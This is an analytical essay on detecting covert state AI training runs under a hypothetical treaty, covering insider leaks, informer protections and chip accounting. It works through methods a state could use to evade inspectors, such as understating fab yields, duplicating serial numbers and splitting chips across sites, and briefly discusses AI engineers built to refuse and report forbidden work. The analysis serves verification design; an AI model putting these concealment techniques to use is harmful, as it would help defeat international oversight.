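The best recent evidence on whether Chinese employees talk comes from the EUV lithography project in Shenzhen, which Reuters exposed in December 2025. The government classified the work under national security, and recruits were told that nobody outside the compound could know what they were building or that they were there. A veteran engineer from ASML received a large signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognised former ASML colleagues who also had aliases, and he was told to use the aliases at work. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts, and a separate camera films each desk.

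Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, has similar rules. Staff on its semiconductor teams often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the working week. Huawei restricts phone use on teams with more sensitive tasks, and it isolates the teams from one another so that few employees know the scope of the work.

The project leaked anyway. Two people with knowledge of it gave Reuters most of the story, a third confirmed parts of it, and four people familiar with Huawei's operations described the company's role. They revealed the city, the machine's purpose and condition, the government's target date and the origin of some foreign parts, all of which would interest a treaty inspector. Reuters does not say whether its sources worked in the laboratory or heard about it from people who did. Somebody in government may have wanted the story published, since Professor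 Ahn, whom Jo interviewed, suspects Beijing of advertising its EUV progress. A deliberate leak seems less likely here, because the sources also described poor optics, parts obtained through intermediaries and an official target date that people close to the project thought too early.

China began recruiting chip specialists from abroad in 2019, and the team finished its prototype in early 2025, but the story did not leak until most of a year later. With the same delay, a three-month training run would have ended long before the leak.

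The project may also have been easier to penetrate than a covert training run would be. It involved thousands of engineers and depended on people who had worked in the Netherlands, some of whom had become citizens of other countries. Journalists can find their friends and former colleagues abroad. Two current ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. China has many AI engineers who have never worked abroad, so its government could staff a training run without recruiting in Europe.

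### The allegations about Huawei's Pangu model

An anonymous complaint from 2025 was a weaker kind of disclosure. On 4 July an unidentified group or person called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei's language model Pangu Pro MoE had an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that Pangu Pro was the first large model made entirely on Ascend chips.

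HonestAGI had compared the statistical patterns in the two models' weights, which anyone could do because both companies had published them. Somebody later deleted the analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. A second anonymous author then claimed inside knowledge. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* describes this person as an employee who said that Huawei had used other companies' models to catch up with rivals. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, calls the accuser a former employee. The laboratory's director, Wang Yunhe, resigned in 2026. DIGITIMES reported that his departure revived interest in the affair, but did not show that the affair caused him to leave.

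Nobody has publicly confirmed who the second author was or whether the allegations were true. If the author did work at Huawei, the episode shows that an employee of a closely watched company could publish a damaging claim on a foreign website. But the claim embarrassed a company and did not expose a state secret, so the author risked much less than someone reporting a covert training run would. Outsiders could also test part of the claim only because the weights were published. A government that secretly trained a forbidden model would not publish it, so an anonymous post would be one person's word against an official denial.

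### Insiders in earlier state programmes

Older cases more closely resemble a government-ordered treaty breach. The Soviet and Iraqi programmes in the table broke international obligations. The other two did not, but they show how insiders behave when a state tries to hide a very large project. The staff numbers are rough, and two come from the informers themselves.

| Programme | Staff | Time hidden | Who revealed it | What outsiders already knew |
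|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat (biological weapons) | About 30,000 at its peak, by Alibek's account | About 15 years, 1974 to 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, to Britain in 1989; Ken Alibek, to the United States in 1992 | The United States had suspected a breach since an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 |
| Iraq, biological weapons | Probably hundreds | About 10 years, 1985 to 1995 | Hussein Kamel, to UN inspectors in Jordan | Inspectors had traced imports of bacterial growth medium, and Iraq had admitted making germ agents |
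| Israel, Dimona (nuclear weapons) | About 2,700, by Vanunu's account | About 20 years, to 1986 | Mordechai Vanunu, to the *Sunday Times* | The reactor had been public since 1960, and the CIA believed by 1974 that Israel had bombs |
| United States, Manhattan Project | About 130,000 at its peak | 3 years, 1942 to 1945 | Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, to the Soviet Union | Soviet intelligence had seen British reports on the bomb since 1941 |

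In every case someone outside already suspected something, and the insider supplied detail or proof. Iraq is the clearest example. Inspectors had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought far more growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government feared what he would say, so before he could reveal much, it led the inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents on his farm and blamed him for hiding them. Cartel members confess under leniency programmes for a similar reason.

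Pasechnik's report had a slower effect. He directed an institute in Leningrad and contacted the British during a business trip to France. Britain and the United States took the matter up privately with the Soviet leadership in 1990. Soviet officials denied the programme and misled the British and American experts who visited four of its sites in January 1991. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the breach only in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so even after an accurate report from a senior insider, Britain and the United States were left to dispute the facts with the Soviet Union directly.

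Pasechnik, Alibek, Kamel and Vanunu all talked after leaving their countries. Fuchs and Hall did not have to leave, because Soviet couriers came to them. Both worked at Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer had persuaded the army to let scientists discuss the whole problem. Most workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what they were making, so they could have revealed much less.

The consequences for informers varied widely. Kamel accepted a promise of pardon and went home in February 1996, and within days gunmen killed him and several of his relatives. Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Fuchs served nine years in Britain. Hall never faced charges, and Alibek settled in the United States.

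The table leaves out every programme that stayed secret, since nobody can list those. South Africa's programme may show what they look like. The government employed about 1,000 people in total over the years to build six nuclear bombs, then dismantled the bombs and announced in 1993 that it had done so. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977, but no employee had published the story. If President F. W. de Klerk had kept quiet, the details might still be unknown.

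### Estimating the chance of a leak

The physicist David Grimes tried to put a number on this. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that supposed plots such as a faked moon landing would have come apart long ago. His model assumes that one leak from an insider, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose a secret. If *N* people know it and each has a chance *p* of leaking it in any year, the chance *L* that it comes out within *t* years is

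*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

The inner bracket, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year. Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals by assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

| Scandal | Staff counted | Years before exposure | Estimated *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
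| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

He used the lowest value, about four in a million, to favour the conspirators. For 1,000 people, the inner bracket of the formula is 0.0041. Multiplying by five years gives 0.0204, which corresponds to a 2.0% chance of exposure. For 5,000 people over the same five years, the chance is 9.6%. Using the FBI's value gives very different results.

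| People who know | One year, lowest *p* | One year, FBI *p* | Five years, lowest *p* | Five years, FBI *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% | 2.0% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 51% | 9.6% | 97% |

A flaw in the formula makes it understate the larger risks. Grimes treats the yearly chance of a leak as an average number of leaks, so the one-year risk can never exceed 63%, however many people know. Letting each person leak independently would raise the 51% in the table to 71% but barely change the figures for the lowest *p*. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a separate mistake in the equations for groups whose size changes over time. This mistake does not affect the constant groups used here. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model to the pandemic with the same lowest value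 of *p*, so it adds no new evidence about how often people leak.

The data are the bigger problem. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Hagen (2022) objects that there are only three scandals, that they are very unlike one another, and that all of them were exposed. The Tuskegee researchers had published their results in medical journals, so there was less of a secret to leak. Hagen also relays the philosopher M Dentith's point that the people who exposed these scandals had discovered the wrongdoing and had not taken part in it. Using only exposed secrets makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Grimes concedes that this bias may exist but thinks his cautious choices outweigh it.

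One of those choices instead makes the estimated risk much lower. Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer people knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, the same six years would imply a *p* of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the five-year risk for a group of 1,000 would rise from 2% to 44%. Nobody knows the right number. The model shows how the risk grows with the number of people and the time, but its probabilities are too uncertain for a treaty body to plan around.

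It also allows a rough comparison with companies. In the invented example used for suppliers, each independent party had a 10% chance of reporting. For the chance of a leak over five years to match that of one such party, about 5,200 people would have to know the state's secret at Grimes's lowest *p*, or about 90 at the FBI's *p*.

Dividing a project into compartments makes *N* much smaller than the number of employees. If 5,000 people work on a project and only 200 understand it, the five-year risk of a leak at the lowest *p* falls from 9.6% to 0.4%. Grimes thinks secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

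A treaty can bring the number of employees able to recognise a breach back up if it makes governments declare what computing hardware they have. A technician who does not know what a cluster is calculating may still know that it sits in a hall listed as empty. For this reason, Baker and colleagues want employees to see some of their employer's declarations.

Automation helps a state hide a breach by reducing the number of employees who know about it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty restricting that research takes effect. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require automated engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it, perhaps only a handful, would know about the breach.

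Hagen reports another objection, from the philosopher David Coady, that a secret does not have to last. Many plots succeed if they stay hidden until the plotters have what they wanted. A state that trains a forbidden model in three months keeps the model even if an engineer talks a year later. A late report could not undo the training, but it could still lead to sanctions, and fear of sanctions might deter the state beforehand.

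### What an informer in China risks

An engineer who knew of a covert run in China would probably hold a state secret. The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, requires people in secret posts to get approval before they travel abroad. After they leave the job, the state restricts their travel and choice of employer for a further period. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they think that person might harm national security abroad. These rules let the state block the kind of business trip that an informer like Pasechnik needs.

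Chinese courts can and do impose the death penalty for passing secrets to foreigners. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced that a court had sentenced to death a former research-institute engineer, surnamed Liu, who had copied files before leaving his job and sold them to a foreign intelligence agency. Liu was selling secrets, not reporting a crime, but Chinese law does not clearly distinguish the two when the recipient is foreign.

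An engineer who asks a colleague whether the project is legal could also be reported by that colleague for a reward. Under rules from 2022, China's Ministry of State Security pays citizens who report threats to national security, with 100,000 yuan ($14,000) or more for the most valuable information.

If China joined a treaty, it could write an exception into these laws for reports to inspectors. That would help an employee who reported a breach by a company or province acting on its own. It would help much less if the leadership had ordered the training run, because prosecutors could charge the employee with revealing some other secret learned at the same workplace, and the court could try the case in a closed hearing.

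### What treaties could offer

Proposals for AI treaties concentrate on offering informers safe ways to talk, money and refuge. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary tools for private communication, such as the anonymous network Tor, do not protect people if the state has compromised their computers or is filming them. They propose that each country regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. If every visit lasts the same time, the employer cannot tell who talked. Inspectors could also use these visits to interview staff who had not volunteered anything.

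Sending every employee to the inspectors would be impractical, since TSMC alone has around 100,000, so the state would have to identify the relevant people. It could leave some out or send impostors. Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could check publications and social media for missing names, and that anyone in the group might reveal the deception. These safeguards should work reasonably well at a known laboratory, but they would do little at a site like the one in Shenzhen, where staff use false names and their presence is not officially acknowledged.

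Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, as an example of how to reward informers. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that breaks a treaty is unlikely to pay a fine that could be shared, so the treaty's members would need to set up a fund and choose another basis for payment. They could base rewards on the value of the machines. Five thousand H100s cost about $156 million at the 2025 price, and 10% to 30% of that would be $16 million to $47 million. That is far more than the state's own offer to engineers in the recruitment drive that staffed the EUV project, where signing bonuses started at $420,000 to $700,000.

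Large rewards and the prospect of asylum attract liars. An Iraqi engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his account to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and he admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. Baker and colleagues propose paying informers only once someone can independently confirm their allegations. Honest informers would then have to wait for their money, possibly for years, while already in danger.

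Baker and colleagues suggest asylum for informers, as does Scher, who would extend the guarantee to their families. Two events in China in 2012 show how much the outcome depends on the country that receives the request. In February Wang Lijun, the former police chief of Chongqing, entered the American consulate in Chengdu and told diplomats about a murder involving the family of the city's Party leader. He left after about a day in the custody of officials from Beijing, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. In April the blind activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest and reached the American embassy. After weeks of negotiation he flew to New York with his wife and two children. His nephew stayed behind and went to prison for injuring officials who had broken into the family's home while searching for Chen.

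A treaty could remove some of this uncertainty if its members promised in advance to admit informers and their relatives. It would have to specify which relatives, since a guarantee for a wife and children would not have covered Chen's nephew. The informer would still have to reach the border or the embassy, but a state can shelter someone effectively once he is inside its territory. For example, ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, and according to Reuters he now does business in Beijing with government support.

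Scher also wants leaders to declare publicly that taking part in secret AI development is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. He cites the CIA director James Schlesinger, who in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who had ordered a covert run could make the declaration without meaning it. The declaration would be more useful against a ministry or a general acting alone, because staff could report to their own government with its apparent approval.

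The main objection to these measures is that a determined state can suppress informers before they say anything. Baker and colleagues accept that rewards and asylum may not overcome a major effort to divide up knowledge and choose loyal people. The treaty can discourage suppression by making contact with inspectors routine, because a government that cancelled visits or withheld a named engineer would then be openly breaking a rule. This deterrent applies only to people the inspectors know to ask for.

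## Finding a breach when no organisation will report it

If no company can report a covert run and no employee does, inspectors have to find it by measurement. Baker and colleagues divide this work into checking the machines a country has declared and searching for machines it has left out. A government would cheat wherever it was least likely to be caught, so a treaty is only as strong as the weaker of these two checks. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

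In the earlier invented example, a government would go ahead with a secret run unless the chance of detection was at least about 17%. Without informers the chance was 10%, so inspectors would have to raise it by about 7 percentage points to deter the run.

### What inspectors can measure

AI accelerators give off nothing as distinctive as the radiation that lets a detector find uranium, and from a distance they look like other computer hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres. They think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered.

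The table lists the main ways to find a breach that no organisation will report. The periods in years are Scher and Thiergart's estimates, which assume that governments want the treaty to work.

| Method | What inspectors measure | What a state stack could falsify | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Number and serial numbers | The register, or the serial numbers themselves | Under a year |
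| Watching the gates of declared data centres | Chips that enter or leave | Little at the gate, but chips can go to other sites | Under two years |
| Reconciling wafers, memory and finished chips | Whether output matches inputs | Yields and scrap | Needs access to factories more than new technology |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | The apparent purpose of a building | Under a year |
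| Power records | Size and steadiness of the load | Anything a state grid company supplies | Now, for large sites |
| Teardowns | Maker, die size, type of memory | Which chips leave the country | Now |
| Short-notice inspections | What a building contains | The contents, if inspectors arrive late | Legal precedent exists |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Who attends and what they have rehearsed | Now |

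Satellites and power records work best for finding large sites. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre with 100,000 H100s to be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably easy as well. They are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. A covert run on 5,000 H100s falls in the uncertain part of this range. It would need about 11 megawatts, which an industrial plant could plausibly use. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. A government could also split the chips among five smaller sites and accept slower training.

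Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a data centre from satellites can create new witnesses. For example, a government that built one under water might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work. But if the state controls the supply chain, that company would answer to the same government. Inspectors should trust another country's photographs of power lines more than the grid company's figures, because the state cannot edit those photographs.

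The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies more on registers. Each country would have 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and would update the list at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could then count a random sample. But if Huawei makes the processors and assigns their serial numbers, it could give two processors the same number and declare only one, so inspectors would need to attach their own seals.

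A government could also use declared machines for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues don't rely on records kept by the chip itself, as an outsider who distrusts a cloud company ordinarily can, because the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user may all be working together for one government. They propose separate sensors, examined by both sides, on power lines or network cables, and a small computer under joint guard that repeats samples of the declared work. These checks have a margin of error. Five thousand H100s would be about 6% of the computing power planned for DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia, so sensors with an error of 10% could miss them.

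Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction, which needs no access to anyone's code. Operators would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Operators could still use the groups to answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train one large model. On the assumptions used earlier, though, 128 H100s alone would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. Under that treaty, the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to watch how long each one worked on the same task.

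If inspectors could take processors at random from declared data centres and tear them down, they could check that the dies came from the declared factory and measure their size, which determines how many fit on a wafer. Scher adds that a teardown can reveal whether a country's chips are improving faster than a treaty allows. It cannot reveal how many other chips exist, and the government could keep an undeclared type out of inspectors' reach.

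Inspectors have to get inside a suspected building before anyone can empty it. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, nobody has ever used this power. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for AI violations. The draft treaty would put declared clusters within 12 hours' travel of an international airport, but a secret site could be anywhere. A government might refuse entry and be accused of obstruction rather than let inspectors find the machines. Baker and colleagues would treat such a refusal as a sign of a breach, as nuclear inspectors can.

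Interviews may expose people who do not want to confess, because colleagues who have to invent two years of ordinary work may contradict each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to interview staff, and Scher suggests that the interviewee's own government could oversee the interview to prevent abuse. In a state-controlled AI supply chain, that would put an official from the suspected government in the room. Lie detectors would not solve the problem, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

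In June 2026, Scher still thought that most ways of checking how chips are used needed significant research, but that interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering could begin at once. Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips that can prove their location were two to four years away. Until such tools exist, the best defence against secret data centres is to know how many chips a country has made.

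### Hiding chips in the yield

Chip accounting compares what goes into a factory with what comes out. If inspectors know how many wafers a foundry has processed and how many dies fit on each, the yield tells them how many good dies to expect. A government that wants some undeclared dies can therefore understate the yield:

hidden dies = wafers × dies per wafer × (true yield − declared yield)

Suppose SMIC processes 50,000 wafers in a year for the Ascend 950, each with room for 140 dies. Its true yield is 35%, the figure that Epoch AI's example implies for a die of this size. Each processor needs two dies, and a fifth of processors fail in packaging.

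| | True figures | Declared figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Dies printed | 7,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Yield | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Working dies | 2,450,000 | 2,425,000 |
| Finished processors | 980,000 | 970,000 |

The missing 10,000 processors have the computing power of 5,000 H100s. Understating the yield by about 0.4 percentage points would therefore hide enough processors for a covert run, and understating it by a full point would hide 28,000. Engineers constantly adjust a new process, so its yield can change by more than that in a month without anyone cheating.

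Inspectors could test a sample of dies to check the yield. The uncertainty in a yield *y* measured on *n* random dies is about √(*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*). To reduce this to a third of the gap between the true and declared yields, they would have to test about 160,000 dies, or more than 1,100 wafers. In practice they would need more, because defects vary from wafer to wafer. They would also need their own test equipment and Huawei's test data, since a foundry can set its machines to reject good dies.

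Counting every die would be safer. Under the draft treaty, a broken AI chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. If the same rule covered dies, all seven million would have to end up either in a processor or in a pile that inspectors watched being crushed, and the declared yield would no longer matter. The government could still keep 25,000 good dies and put scrap saved from before the treaty in the pile instead. To prevent this, inspectors would have to record wafers at the start of production and follow them to the end.

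Memory records provide a second check, but their value depends on who makes the memory. Suppose Huawei also makes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in a year, each with six stacks of HBM, and wants to hide 10,000 of them. Allowing for packaging failures, the year's production uses 1.8 million good stacks, of which the hidden processors account for 75,000. If CXMT makes the stacks with a true yield of 25%, it can hide those 75,000 by declaring a yield of 24%. The memory records would then agree with the false records for logic dies.

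If a foreign company had sold Huawei those 1.8 million stacks, its records would show the full number. Huawei would have to explain the gap by claiming that 23.3% of processors had failed in packaging instead of 20%. That is a much bigger discrepancy than one percentage point of memory yield, and inspectors could ask to see the failed processors. A foreign supplier therefore makes the deception harder even if its managers don't know about the covert run.

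### Few factories, but one set of records

State control has one advantage for inspectors, because it leaves few places to watch. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories worldwide that make the most advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain but still think monitoring production is quite feasible. In China that would mostly mean watching SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's own factories. The Chinese government can also order all these companies to admit inspectors at once. In the United States, private owners could challenge such an order in court, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the government might have to buy their chips compulsorily to bring the chips together.

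A state that controls its AI supply chain could order the companies in it to make their records match. Inspectors were able to trace the growth medium for Iraq's biological weapons because foreign suppliers kept their own sales records. If Iraq had made the medium itself, officials could have recorded a false production figure that matched its hospitals' needs.

Concentration therefore makes it easier to count physical objects but harder to catch a breach by comparing documents. Twenty inspectors in SMIC's advanced lines could learn more than a hundred reading reports from the foundry, the memory maker and the data centres, because one office might have written all the reports. Having few sites helps only if inspectors know about all of them. For now outsiders can check this fairly well, since a secret factory would need lithography machines and ASML knows where it installed and serviced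 most of China's. Chinese-made machines would weaken that check. On balance, concentration favours the inspectors, but only if they can get inside the factories and foreign companies still know where the machines are.

### Do export controls remove witnesses?

Export controls could make breaches even harder to detect. The American rules of 2022 led toolmakers to withdraw engineers who might have noticed a secret production line. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers, which cannot safely report anything to foreigners. If this continues, the last foreigners with regular access to Chinese factories may be gone by the time a treaty needs them to report breaches.

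American controls are only part of the reason China is replacing foreign suppliers. China's government was funding CXMT in 2016, years before the strictest American rules, and it chose to ban foreign chips from state-funded data centres. Beijing would probably have replaced many foreign suppliers anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

The witnesses who leave may also have known little. Samsung's and ASML's records are useful for chip accounting, but neither company is likely to discover a training run.

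Sales also add computing power, sometimes a lot. The Nvidia accelerators that reached China in the first half of 2026 would be enough for at least 20 covert runs at once. In return, Nvidia would learn how many it had sold and to whom. Selling accelerators to gain a witness would be a mistake for a treaty body, because it would supply the main thing a breach requires. Scher and Thiergart also argue that export controls help verification by leaving fewer countries with large numbers of chips, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections.

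Foreign suppliers provide leverage as well as information. China's advanced factories would run short of Japanese photoresist within months of a cut-off, so the threat of one might deter a breach or force the government to admit inspectors. That leverage lasts only while China depends on foreign supplies, and every use encourages it to find a substitute. A cut-off would also end the contact through which suppliers learn about the factories.

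Export controls have created some informers too. Without them, Exyte and TSMC would have had no violation to report to the American authorities.

The case against controls is weak for finished accelerators and stronger for servicing and materials, which bring foreign companies back to the factories every few weeks or months. Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the approval of an executive council led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want stricter rules for equipment because it lasts for years and a country could leave the treaty after building up its factories. Their reasoning is sound for new machines. A treaty could block sales of new machines and still let foreign engineers maintain the ones already in China. That would preserve most of the information these visits provide, but it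 would also keep SMIC's machines running.

### Putting an outsider back into the chain

A treaty could also create an independent party where none is left. A resident inspector, who works permanently at a factory or data centre, comes close to passing all three tests. Other governments decide whether the inspector keeps the job, and an inspector who stays silent about a breach puts their own career at risk. The host country cannot imprison the inspector if the treaty grants immunity, and although it can expel the inspector, doing so would alert the other members.

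The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors less access. For 13 years, each side could watch the gates of one of the other's former missile factories and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but could not enter the factory.

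Inspectors at the gate of a chip factory would be much less useful. The 25,000 dies hidden in the example would fill less than eight litres and weigh about 18 kilograms, so one person could carry them out in a rucksack. Inspectors would have to work inside, where machines test the wafers and cut them into dies, and at the packaging plant. China would have to let foreigners, including Americans, whose government blacklisted SMIC, watch some of its most closely guarded industrial processes. The United States would have to admit inspectors to Intel's factories and TSMC's plants in Arizona. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, and the same approach might make factory inspectors more acceptable.

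Breaches would be even harder to find at military sites. The draft treaty allows lighter checks at sensitive facilities, with more automatic equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. Los Alamos would probably qualify, as would any Chinese data centre that Beijing called military. If the exemption were broad, a government could put a covert run at one of these sites.

Reporting duties in sales and service contracts would make use of outside companies that already supply or service the equipment. A contract for maintaining a lithography machine could require the machine's owner to let ASML report its location, how many wafers it had exposed and any unusual orders for parts. Scher proposes a similar role for design-software companies and foundries, which could check that customers were working only on permitted chips. A contract for accelerators could require the buyer to disclose their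 location and allow spot checks. The United States already attaches security and reporting conditions to the Nvidia chips it lets G42 buy in Abu Dhabi.

China would have to exempt these reports from its secrecy laws and its 2026 decrees on foreign sanctions. It would also have to stop its companies from switching to a Chinese supplier to avoid the reporting duty. A treaty could require Chinese toolmakers to file the same reports, but inspectors could not treat them as independent evidence. A Chinese promise to keep buying some essential supply, such as photoresist, from abroad would be more effective. Beijing has spent years trying to escape that kind of dependence, so it would probably demand a great deal in return.

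Inspectors also need a baseline count of the chips a country already has. Each government could declare its stocks of finished accelerators, logic dies and HBM, including broken ones. Inspectors could check part of China's declaration against foreign sales records, such as those for the memory it bought from Samsung in 2024. Beijing would have to reveal how much computing power it has and where, and admit to smuggled chips, which Scher and colleagues estimate at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. It might agree only if other countries promised not to punish past smuggling.

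Inspectors would again have a tiny margin for error. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production in 2025 and 2026 comes to about 2.3 million processors, so leaving 0.5% of them undeclared would be enough for a covert run. But accelerators usually last only a few years. If inspectors could account for nearly everything made after the treaty began, a hidden stockpile would become less useful each year because the government would have no undeclared chips to replace the ones that failed.
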